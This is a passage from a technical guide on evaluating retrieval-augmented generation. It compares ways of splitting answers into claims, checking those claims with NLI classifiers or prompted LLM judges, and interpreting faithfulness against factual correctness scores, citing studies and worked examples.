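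Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 10% and e_r is 5%. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 60% to 75%, the left side is 0.675 and the right side is 0.57, so splitting is better. If it raises a strong checker's accuracy only from 90% to 93%, the left side is 0.837 and the right side is 0.855, so using the whole text is better. The researchers didn't measure the two kinds of error separately, so the formula is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting it.

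Their results probably overstate the harm for factual correctness scoring. They ran a separate search for each claim, whereas the Ragas metric checks all of a response's claims against one fixed reference, so search errors don't build up. The metric also needs separate claims to report what share of them is correct.

Splitting errors, however, affect both uses. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where the checker was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting, and grouped the causes into four types:

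- The splitter omits context, such as a key detail or the causal link between two events.
- It writes vague claims, with phrases such as "this event" or a bare "they".
- It breaks simple facts into too many pieces or repeats them.
- It changes the meaning of the original.

The FActScore prompt tended to split too finely, while VeriScore tended to leave out context. Having a model identify the errors in a split and then revise it raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with the FActScore prompt from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers.

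They also varied the number of claims directly, using texts made of one to nine annotated sentences. At every length, the best result came from splitting the text into no more claims than it had sentences. But each sentence was already an annotated claim, so this doesn't mean that one claim is enough for a compound sentence like the one about Einstein.

### Isolating a fact without losing its context

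Two of the requirements for a usable claim conflict, because making a claim smaller removes context and restoring that context makes it larger again. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a false sentence about the film director Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema."

A plain split gives three claims: that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema and that he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false, but "he" is unidentified in all three. If a model then adds context to each claim, it may write that Tarantino was an influential 1930s director, that he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director, and that he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s. All three are now false, because adding context copied the wrong decade from the second claim into the other two.

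A different drawback of adding context before splitting is that a true fact the response stated once can count several times. If the added context makes every sentence in a biography refer to "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker", the splitter extracts the claim that he is an American filmmaker from each one.

DnDScore gives the checker the source document, a small claim and a version of that claim with context added, and instructs it to judge only the original claim. The checker can use the context to identify who "he" is, for example, without having to verify the context too.

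The researchers tried several arrangements on the same set of FActScore biographies, using the Russell-inspired prompt for the separate splitting step.

| Claims checked | Context available to the checker | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | None | 33.0% |
| Split, then context added | Only what is in the claim | 46.0% |
| Split only | The same claims with context added | 46.4% |
| Context added, then split | Only what is in the claim | 44.6% |
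| Context added, then split | The full sentence with context added | 61.5% |

The first three rows use the same 43.5 claims per biography, so the rise of 13 points comes entirely from context. Wanner and colleagues also wrote a single prompt that produces each claim with and without added context, and compared the verdicts. Adding context changed about 16% of the claims from unsupported to supported and about 3% from supported to unsupported. In nearly half of the changes to supported, the added context had replaced a pronoun.

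Added context can also be wrong. One split contained the true claim that Fuerza Guerrera, a Mexican wrestler, began his career. The model added another wrestler's name as his alias, so the ordinary checker rejected the claim. With the DnDScore method, the checker accepted the claim because it did not have to judge the alias.

The highest percentage in the table isn't necessarily the most accurate, because the comparison shows how much scores change, and only a few worked examples show which verdicts were right. The checker was also a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably handle an unexplained "he" better. Still, a response full of pronouns could score lower than one that states the same facts but repeats names.

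### Claimify

Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, is more cautious and produces no claim when a sentence's meaning is unclear. It takes the question and the answer as input, and a language model processes each sentence of the answer in three stages, along with some of the surrounding text.

1. **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can discard the sentence, keep it as it is or rewrite it without the unverifiable parts.
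2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. If readers of the question and surrounding text would probably agree on one reading, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence.
3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what is left into claims that stand alone. It puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can see what it added.

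Selection also affects factual correctness scores. If a response calls the Moon landing "a triumph of the human spirit" and the splitter turns this into a claim, a purely factual reference won't support it, so precision falls.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore; DnD, the single prompt from the DnDScore paper; and SAFE, which extends the FActScore prompt and adds context in a separate step. All four splitters used GPT-4o. The test used 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim, and 63% did.

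| Splitter | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable details that the claims cover | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.6% |

For the last column, the researchers wrote a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched Bing for evidence on both the original and the new version, and compared the verdicts. The differences in that column are small, and the one between Claimify and VeriScore wasn't statistically significant.

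A good prompt rarely produces claims that the response doesn't support. In the comparison on biographies, the prompts scored 94% to 98% for faithfulness. Coverage is a bigger concern for hallucination detection, because a checker can't catch an invented detail that the claims leave out. VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful, but they left out 44% of the verifiable details. Claimify left out about 12%. DnD kept the most, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the answer.

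Claimify's main advantage was its balance between keeping verifiable details and leaving out unverifiable ones. It scored 83.7% on a measure combining the two, while the next best splitter scored 62.5%. Removing the selection stage lowered Claimify's score to 54.4%, and removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9%.

GPT-4o also graded the splits, which could favor some methods over others. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 97% of its coverage labels and 75 of 80 faithfulness judgments. The test covered only one set of answers. Claimify may also accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because the sentence contains no ambiguous word, even though nobody can check it without knowing the period.

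Discarding unclear sentences is reasonable for someone checking facts and trying to avoid false accusations, and it affected at most 5.4% of sentences with any of the three models tested. But Claimify discards the whole sentence even if part of it is clear, so an evaluator looking for hallucinations should list the discarded sentences separately for someone to read.

### Scoring and training the splitter

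Hand-checking splits is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to grade them. Huang's DecMetrics uses an NLI model to compute three scores. Completeness is the probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports. The third score, semantic entropy, measures variety. The model puts claims in the same group if one entails the other, and the score is

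−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four unrelated claims score 1.39 with natural logarithms. If three of the four are paraphrases of each other, the score falls to 0.56, and a single unsplit sentence scores 0.

None of the three scores is enough by itself. A splitter that returns the original text gets full marks for completeness and correctness, and one that writes unrelated nonsense gets high entropy. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, at 2.62, but a correctness of only 11%.

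Huang then used the three scores as rewards to train small splitters. The largest, with 0.78 billion parameters, reached 93.7% for completeness and 99.0% for correctness. Qwen3-32B, a general model about 40 times as large, reached 95.7% and 94.8%. But training and testing on the same score tends to inflate the result. In fact-checking, all seven checkers tested were less accurate with the new splitter's claims than with the whole text, and the best fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the loss to the rule for combining verdicts, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole text unsupported.

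Another approach rewards a splitter for helping the checker reach the right verdict. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate splits from one with 405 billion. They then trained it further with a reward that gave equal weight to correct formatting, the accuracy of the checker's verdict and a quality checklist. A separate language model applied the checklist, which covers points such as whether a claim names the people it is about and whether it adds anything unsupported.

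Averaged over six test settings, the checker's verdicts had an F1 of 71.8% with the trained splitter, a modest gain over 69.8% with the VeriScore prompt, and 65.5% with the FActScore prompt. This F1 measures the verdicts against human labels and is not the factual correctness score. The splitter produced 8.1 claims per text on average, compared with 22.9 for the FActScore prompt. Because its reward came from one checker, MiniCheck, the splitter may also have learned what suits that checker, and a team using a different one would have to test it again.

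*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. The system links the people, things and dates in a sentence that are part of the same fact. If the links form one compact network, it checks the sentence whole. If the network is spread out or in separate pieces, it checks each link alongside the full sentence, and writes new claims only for the parts it couldn't settle. On average across five language models, this gave the best results among the methods compared. It would need some adaptation for factual correctness scoring, because precision is hard to interpret when one unit is a whole sentence and the next is a single link.

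### Checks before comparing scores

The most useful check is to read a sample of claims beside the original answers. A reader who compares each claim with its answer can find additions, changed meanings and unexplained pronouns. To find omissions, the reader has to go through the answer and mark any detail that no claim covers. The references need the same check, because if a detail is missing from their claims, its absence from the answer can't be counted as an omission.

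When several systems are compared, the splitter has to be the same for all of them, including the language model, the prompt with its examples, and the settings for atomicity and coverage. If any of these changes, the older answers need scoring again. Otherwise, the effect of a new splitter prompt on the scores could be mistaken for an improvement in the system.

Evaluators should also report the average number of claims per response and per reference. A response with one invented claim has a precision of 0.80 if it contains 5 claims and 0.95 if it contains 20. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether a system with higher precision invents less or says more. If the number of claims changes suddenly but the answers stay about the same length, that is a good reason to check the splitter first.

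## Checking each claim by natural language inference

After a splitter lists the claims, a checker decides whether a text supports each one. The Ragas metric prompts a general language model to do this, but a developer can also use a smaller model trained only to judge entailment. The two kinds of checker tend to make different mistakes. With either kind, the choice of labels, input and strictness can change the score.

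### Classifiers and prompted models

A classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each label. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, uses a version of the small language model DeBERTa-v3 further trained on five collections of labelled text pairs. The model's labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction.

Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) returns only one number, an estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is consistent with the premise. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives an example in which the premise is "I am in the United States", the hypothesis is "I am in California", and the score is 0.3. The hypothesis could be true given the premise, but the premise doesn't establish it.

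A prompted language model receives instructions, worked examples, the text and the claims, and writes an answer. In the Ragas format, the answer for each claim contains the statement, a reason and a verdict of 1 or 0. The table shows how each kind of checker would handle the California claim. The HHEM score is published, and the other two outputs are invented to show the format.

| Checker | Input | Output |
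|---|---|---|
| HHEM | Premise and hypothesis | 0.3 |
| Three-label classifier | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment 0.05, neutral 0.92, contradiction 0.03 |
| Prompted model, Ragas format | Instructions, examples, context and a list of statements | Statement: "I am in California." Reason: "The context mentions the United States but no state." Verdict: 0 |

The developer has to choose a threshold to turn a score of 0.3 into a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, sets it at the middle of the scale, usually 0.5. Most checkers give scores close to one end or the other, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Bespoke Labs' *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that* suggests skipping the verdicts and averaging the probabilities. The California claim would then add 0.3 to the total instead of 0.

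A person can read the written reason and see where the model went wrong, whereas a classifier gives no explanation. But asking for reasoning doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, trained a checker that could either answer directly or reason first, and found no difference in results between the two modes.

Prompted models also need a program to extract the verdict from their output. When Ispas and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the checker, its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.64 if the program searched for the verdict with a loose text pattern, 0.49 with a strict pattern, and 0.41 when an extra step forced the output into a fixed structure. The meaning of a numeric verdict also varies between tools. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a verdict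 of 1 means that the answer is hallucinated, the reverse of its meaning in Ragas.

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares ways of checking claims about videos. It reports that a general language model's verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt, while a small NLI classifier gave stable verdicts and caught most of the invented claims. These results come from a single video system, so text checkers may be less sensitive to prompt wording.

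### Two labels or three

Like Ragas, MiniCheck gives contradicted and unmentioned claims the same label, because contradictions are rare in its developers' test data. A shared label is enough to calculate precision and to find hallucinations, if that term covers every unsupported claim.

However, merging the labels hides which claims are most likely to be wrong. With a third label, a developer could review contradictions, such as a wrong landing date, before reviewing claims the reference doesn't mention.

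RefChecker (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) keeps all three labels. It writes each claim as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as ("Optimus", "under development by", "Tesla, Inc."), to give claims clear boundaries and avoid overlap. On 2,100 answers labelled by people, seven checkers scored about 10 points higher on average in three-label F1 when they checked triplets instead of whole answers. But a triplet has no obvious place for a date or a condition. The paper gives the example of ("Trump", "president of", "US"), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

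A developer can report the share of triplets with each label, or score entailment as 1, neutral as 0 and contradiction as −1 and average the scores. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) also keeps an "unknown" label, so that claims the evidence can't settle don't count as errors.

A developer also needs a rule for when passages disagree. If one passage dates the landing to 1969 and another to 1968, RefChecker's prompt accepts either year, because support from one passage is enough. The prompt in *Beyond Questions* (2026) would label both years as undetermined. That seems safer when the passages come from unfiltered web search, but it could reject a correct claim because of one misprint.

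The third label, neutral, is also harder to assign. Hu, Ru and colleagues tested Claude 2 on 2,622 triplets that people had labelled neutral. It labelled only 226 of them neutral, 1,830 contradiction and 566 entailment, so it was right about 9% of the time. If neutral and contradiction both count as unsupported, it was right 78% of the time. Claude 2 is an old model, but people confuse these labels too. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) found that annotators had labelled similar claims about missing information sometimes as contradicted and sometimes as unverifiable.

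### How MiniCheck learns from synthetic data

A classifier depends heavily on its training examples. Older NLI datasets mostly pair short texts, while a claim in a model's answer may combine several facts from different parts of a document. MiniCheck therefore used GPT-4 to create harder training examples in two ways.

One way starts from a claim written by a person.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into small facts.
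2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this version becomes an unsupported example.

For instance, the fact might be that Collins did not land on the Moon. The two sentences could be "Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins flew on Apollo 11" and "Only two of the crew, Armstrong and Aldrin, went down to the surface." Without the first sentence, the document no longer shows that Collins was on the mission. The documents with and without that sentence are otherwise very similar, so the model has to learn which detail determines whether the fact is supported.

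The other way starts from a real document, divided into three parts. GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence, and the developers remove sentences from the document one at a time to see which facts in the summary lose their support. They also check each summary against the other two parts, which may support it in different words.

These methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing NLI collection. The best original MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on claims labelled by people, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. A model of the same type and size trained only on the existing collection reached 61.4%. The training examples therefore made a large difference, although all were in English.

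### What the checker gets to read

Short answers often make sense only alongside the question. If a user asks when Apollo 11 landed and the model answers "On 20 July 1969", the claim alone doesn't identify the event. Sardana appended the question to the context to form the premise, and found that HHEM did better than with just the context.

Including the question in the premise could cause problems if the question contains a mistake. For example, if a user asks, "Why did Michael Collins walk on the Moon?", a classifier could treat the question as evidence that he did. It is probably safer to use the question to complete each claim when splitting the answer, or to give it to a prompted model in a separate field, as RefChecker does.

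Length is another problem because many classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. This matters mainly when the claims come from a response to long passages, since a reference is usually short. RefChecker splits long texts into pieces, such as 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and combines the results. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a system that gives the classifier only the passage most similar to the claim. This works if the search finds the right passage and that passage is enough by itself.

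HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, checks a claim against every piece and calculates

Score = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

The two probabilities can come from different pieces. Suppose one piece gives the date of the Apollo 11 landing, and the classifier assigns it an entailment probability of 0.95. Another piece says that Apollo 12 landed on 19 November 1969, and the classifier wrongly assigns it a contradiction probability of 0.60. Subtracting the second probability from the first lowers the score to 0.35, although the claim is correct and the second piece is irrelevant. In other cases, the subtraction would reveal a real conflict that the highest entailment probability alone would not show.

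A prompted model can often take the whole text and several claims at once. Ragas, for example, sends a list of statements in one call and gets back a verdict for each. A classifier checks one pair of passage and claim at a time, so the number of checks grows quickly. MiniCheck calculates that a biography of 110 to 150 words from the FActScore data, with 26 to 41 facts and five documents per fact, requires 130 to 205 checks.

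Sending claims together saves time, but the model could skip one or let its verdict on one influence the next. A program can catch skipped claims by comparing the number of verdicts with the number of claims. A developer can look for influence between claims by rechecking a sample of them one at a time.

### Strict and lenient support

Developers also have to decide how much inference to allow. The stricter Ragas prompt described earlier accepts only what the text states directly, while the prompt in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also accepts what a reader can directly infer. Ispas and colleagues go further in one worked example, where the reference states that the Sun provides heat and light, and the claim is that its primary function is to provide light to the solar system. They call the claim "somewhat supported" and count it as a true positive. A strict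 checker would reject it because the reference doesn't state that providing light is the Sun's primary function.

Many disagreements between checkers come from such borderline cases. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 159 were ambiguous and 117 had the wrong label. In some ambiguous cases, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United. In others, it depended on rounding, such as whether a figure of 1000.3 in the document supports a claim of 1000. Two strong language models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

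Worked examples in the prompt help show how to judge borderline claims. Adding nine examples improved the performance of all but one of the language models that Seo and colleagues tested. A developer could include one example for each common borderline case, such as rounding or an alternative name.

Fine-tuning a classifier on labelled examples can also teach it local rules. Schopf and colleagues tried this on claims from scientific research assistants. Annotators sometimes accepted implied support and sometimes required an explicit statement. Three small fine-tuned models combined reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for a prompted DeepSeek-R1 and 0.43 for GPT-4o. But the test contained only claims on which a human expert and a language model had initially disagreed, which may have put the prompted models at a disadvantage. The fine-tuned models' advantage may be smaller on ordinary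 claims, or where no labelled examples exist.

### Requiring two checkers to agree

Using both kinds of checker can reduce mistakes. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025), a medical benchmark, counts a fact as correct only if an NLI classifier and a prompted GPT-4o mini both support it. Each fact is first checked against the source document, and rejected facts are then checked against Wikipedia. Because a fact can pass without support from the source, the final score is closer to a measure of truth than of faithfulness.

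Eight people with medical backgrounds scored 80 of the generated texts for factual correctness, with two people rating each text. The table compares their average scores with the share of facts that each method accepted.

| Task | Prompted model | Classifier | Both must agree | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
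| Answers from supplied passages | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers without passages | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

Requiring the prompted model and the classifier to agree gave average scores close to the experts' on both kinds of summary. On answers from supplied passages, the prompted model accepted everything, so the combined result was the same as the classifier's. On answers without passages, the combined score was 31 points too low. Even where the averages were similar, the methods and the experts may have disagreed on individual facts.

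Some of the benchmark's other figures look wrong. When answers were checked only against the supplied passages, the prompted model accepted 25.4% of GPT-4o mini's facts. The combined score counts only facts that both methods accept, so it can't be higher than 25.4%, but it is reported as 51.5%, which is about the average of the two methods' scores. The final scores, which include the Wikipedia check, don't have this problem.

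Requiring two checkers to agree before accepting a claim makes the check stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must accept a claim, they will wrongly accept only 1% of unsupported claims but wrongly reject 19% of supported ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile in medicine, where a missed error can do harm.

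*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite rule for claims that the source can support or refute directly. It rejects such a claim only if two trained checkers both reject it. With the same invented error rates, this rule would wrongly reject 1% of supported claims and wrongly accept 19% of unsupported ones.

### Hard cases

The table gives five claims that often cause trouble, with the verdict that a careful reader would give under the usual NLI labels.

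| Difficulty | Text | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The crew landed on the Moon on 20 July and returned to Earth on 24 July. | The crew returned to Earth four days after landing on the Moon. | Entailment |
| Negation | Collins did not walk on the Moon. | Collins walked on the Moon. | Contradiction |
| Hedging | The drug may lower blood pressure. | The drug lowers blood pressure. | Neutral |
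| Two passages | Passage 1: The command module pilot stayed in orbit. Passage 2: Collins was the command module pilot. | Collins stayed in orbit. | Entailment |
| Outside knowledge | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. | Collins stayed in orbit. | Neutral |

Trained checkers struggle with arithmetic more than prompted LLMs do. Sardana compared detectors on questions about financial reports and on questions that involve counting or sorting facts from Wikipedia. Methods that prompted GPT-4o mini found wrong answers better than HHEM and other models trained for the task. One of the prompted methods belongs to Cleanlab, whose code repository hosts the study, but an ordinary LLM judge also beat the trained models. The study graded whole answers, so it doesn't show how often each detector misjudged individual calculations.

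Seo and colleagues found a similar gap on claims about tables and other complex formats. A later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters scored 59.3 on an F1 averaged over supported and unsupported claims, while o1 scored 75.1 with worked examples in its prompt. On more ordinary claims, the gap was about three points. Even o1 made many mistakes on the complex ones, so it may be better to have a program do important calculations.

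The evidence doesn't clearly favor either kind of checker for negation. Simple cases like the one in the table may be easy, but people often deny things indirectly. The MiniCheck paper discusses an interview in which a guest says that airlines' problems are within their control, then adds, "Weather, I understand." The guest has conceded that airlines can't control the weather, so the interview doesn't support a claim that experts dispute this. MiniCheck's developers argue that earlier trained checkers struggled to connect sentences in this way. Schopf and colleagues had a separate label for claims with the opposite meaning, but their F1 of 0.50 is across eight labels, so it doesn't measure performance on negation alone.

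Hedging may be a bigger problem for prompted models. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which LLM judges favored answers that expressed no uncertainty. A judge with that bias could accept "lowers" when the source has only "may lower". That research was about grading answers, so the risk is less certain for single claims.

Clear instructions may help. For medical questions, Sardana gave the judge model Prometheus a grading guide that assigns the lowest score to absolute claims without appropriate uncertainty. Prometheus was one of the two best detectors on those questions, but the guide also listed many other faults, so the result doesn't show that the rule about uncertainty helped.

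Claims that need two passages are especially hard for a classifier that checks one passage at a time. In the table, neither passage alone entails that Collins stayed in orbit, so taking the highest entailment score can't verify the claim, however good the classifier is. MiniCheck assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim, though the paper notes that a user can join several documents together.

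Even with all the evidence in view, a model can misjudge claims that require combining facts. In tests by Seo and colleagues, MiniCheck scored 74.9 on such claims and o1 scored 85.3. The researchers narrowed the gap by adding 25,200 synthetic examples of these claims to the training data for a model with 8 billion parameters, which raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0.

HalluTree sends directly stated claims to small classifiers and claims that require inference to GPT-4o, which sets out its reasoning step by step. With these models, routing claims by type gave an average balanced accuracy of 74.6% on five datasets, compared with 67.2% when every claim went to the classifiers and 72.6% when every claim went through the reasoning process.

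Prompted models are more likely to fail when a claim is true but the text doesn't mention it. Hu, Ru and colleagues tested this by hiding the evidence for claims, which should have made neutral the correct label, and asking checkers to judge them again. For claims from GPT-4's answers to questions with retrieved passages, GPT-4 as a checker still chose entailment 66% of the time, even though it was instructed not to use its own knowledge. An NLI classifier based on the small model RoBERTa did so 9% of the time. With cleaner source texts, the rates were closer, at 36% for GPT-4 and 23% for the classifier. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because GPT-4 Turbo was used to hide the evidence and may have missed some of it.

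This bias can make the factual correctness score depend partly on how famous the facts are. If the reference doesn't mention Collins, a judge that relies on what it learned in training might accept the true claim that he stayed in orbit but reject a true but obscure detail.

A judge's own knowledge can also override a reference that does address the question. Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with incorrect ones and told judges to grade only against the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a loss of 48.7 points. Telling it more firmly to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset.

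GPT-5's result suggests that newer models may have largely overcome this problem. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that GPT-5.2 could be more prone to it, but bases this on how the model performed tasks when the context conflicted with its knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested models directly as judges, so their result is stronger evidence about grading. A developer can run a similar test by changing a few well-known facts in the references and checking whether the verdicts change with them.

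### Cost and speed

Classifiers usually need much less computation because they read a short pair of texts and return a few numbers. The 2026 paper on HallDetect notes that a prompted judge must process the entire document, 700 to 800 words in the paper's tests, and then write out its reasoning. SelfCheck, a method that compares several generated answers, needs five such outputs. Bespoke Labs, which sells the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, advertises verdicts "within milliseconds".

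In the clearest price comparison, from 2024, checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the best of the original MiniCheck models and $107 with GPT-4. At those rates, a test of 1,000 questions with five claims in each response and five in each reference would take 10,000 checks and cost about $0.18 with MiniCheck and $82 with GPT-4. The gap may be much smaller with newer, cheaper language models, especially if each call covers several claims.

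Switching to a classifier also saves money only on checking, since a language model usually still has to split the answers into claims. For a test of a few hundred questions, the savings may not justify using a checker that is weaker at arithmetic and at combining evidence. The savings matter more in a system that checks every answer before a user sees it, where delay matters as well as cost.

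## Choosing the text to compare with: the reference or the context

An evaluator can check an answer's claims against the reference, as factual correctness does, or against the context, as faithfulness does. Ispas and colleagues, for example, label each statement in an answer against either text, depending on the metric. The same answer can score very differently on the two metrics, and the difference often shows what went wrong.

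### Four combinations of high and low scores

Suppose a user asks, "What is the tallest building in the world?" and the reference is "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world." The table shows four responses, each making one claim, with the passage the search step found.

| Passage | Building named in the response | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
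| A current article that names the Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | 1 | 1 | A sound answer |
| A 2006 article that names Taipei 101 | Taipei 101 | 1 | 0 | A faithful answer from a wrong passage |
| An article on lift design that doesn't name the tallest building | Burj Khalifa | 0 | 1 | A right answer from memory |
| The same article on lift design | Shanghai Tower | 0 | 0 | A failure of both |

In the Taipei 101 case, the model did what the developer wanted, but the document was out of date. A stricter prompt wouldn't help, but newer documents or a better search would. When the model names the Burj Khalifa from memory, the user gets the right answer, but the passage doesn't support it, and the model's memory may be wrong about the next question. With the Shanghai Tower, the search found nothing useful and the model guessed. A developer who saw only factual correctness couldn't tell whether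 a wrong answer came from an outdated document or a guess, or whether a right answer came from the passage or the model's memory.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, used the same four categories to label about 93,000 sentences from answers to search queries. One annotator judged whether the supplied documents supported a sentence, and another checked whether it was true, using web searches and other sources. In one example, a document gives 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*, and the answer gives 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote it. Ma and colleagues say he wrote it in 1948 and attribute the mistake to relying too heavily on a correct but misleading source. A strict checker would also call the answer unfaithful, because a publication date doesn't entail a date of writing. The category can therefore depend on how much inference the checker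 allows.

Longer answers usually score between 0 and 1, and each pattern can have other causes. High faithfulness with low factual correctness may only mean that the model included details from the context that the reference left out, as in the Khmer telecom example. It can also mean that the model was too cautious. *Orbit AI* (2026) points out that a response is faithful but incorrect if the model says evidence is missing when the question was answerable.

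### Which score detects hallucination

In the strict sense, a hallucination is a claim that the context doesn't support, so faithfulness is the score that detects it. If faithfulness is 0.8, a fifth of the claims are hallucinations, assuming the splitter and checker made no mistakes. Factual correctness misses hallucinations that happen to match the reference, and it penalizes claims taken straight from the context if the reference doesn't include them. But it also checks whether the answer is right and, through recall, whether anything is missing. This matters when the context is outdated, because a system that repeats it accurately would still get a perfect faithfulness score.

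Some scores called faithfulness, however, only check whether claims contradict the context, not whether the context supports them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used such a score from DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit. Systems that received passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a model that received no passages scored 0.978 because it had no context to contradict. Under the Ragas definition, none of that model's claims would count as supported.

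The meaning of "factual correctness" also varies. In *Benchmarking Vector, Graph and Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Pipelines* (2025), it means accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

### An early comparison at Ericsson

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman et al., 2024), a study at the telecom company Ericsson, calculated both scores for 715 test questions about mobile network standards. Experts wrote the questions and reference answers. The model received only one retrieved passage per question, so the researchers could compare answers based on the right passage with answers based on a wrong one. Their factual correctness score was the factual part of Ragas' older answer correctness metric.

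The table shows the averages for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the standard version of a retriever called BGE.

| Retrieved passage | Questions | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 502 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Wrong | 213 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

When the model was given a wrong passage, factual correctness fell by 0.53 and faithfulness by only 0.20. The model mostly kept to that passage, so many of its answers were probably like the one about Taipei 101.

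When given wrong passages, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on telecom questions had lower faithfulness, at 0.58, but higher factual correctness, at 0.36. Roychowdhury and colleagues concluded that it was answering from what it had learned in training. They would have preferred it not to answer, but a developer who tracked only factual correctness would have seen an improvement.

Experts also judged whether each answer was right. The next table shows how often they agreed with a high or low score.

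| Model and test | Factual correctness alone | Faithfulness alone | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: right when the score is above 0.7 | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned version: right when the score is above 0.7 | 96% | 76% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B: wrong when the score is below 0.3 | 72% | 71% | 84% |
| Fine-tuned version: wrong when the score is below 0.3 | 79% | 70% | 86% |

Adding faithfulness helped identify wrong answers but made almost no difference for right ones. A third version, with additional training on telecom text, showed the same pattern. The percentages don't show how many wrong answers scored above 0.3, so a developer couldn't use them to estimate how many errors this rule would miss. The experts were judging correctness, so the results also don't show how well faithfulness finds unsupported claims.

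One published example shows why a low faithfulness score needs checking. The model correctly answered that the telecom standard CAMEL Phase 3 is a prerequisite for another standard, MSP Phase 2. The judge found one true positive and no errors when it compared the answer with the reference, but it gave the answer a faithfulness of 0 because the passage, in its reading, mentioned a link between the standards without making one a prerequisite. For a different metric, however, the judge extracted a sentence from the passage containing exactly the same claim as the answer, and the human reviewer accepted the extraction. The 0 was therefore probably the judge's mistake, not a sign that the model had answered from memory. Refusals in the published examples also received inconsistent faithfulness scores.

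### What later studies found

Later work suggests that faithfulness scores agree fairly well with human judgments of faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts rated how well the context supported each of 50 answers. The correlation between Ragas faithfulness and each expert's ratings was above 0.77, compared with 0.96 between the two experts. *ragR* (2026) reports that an R implementation of the metric matched annotators' judgments 90% to 93% of the time.

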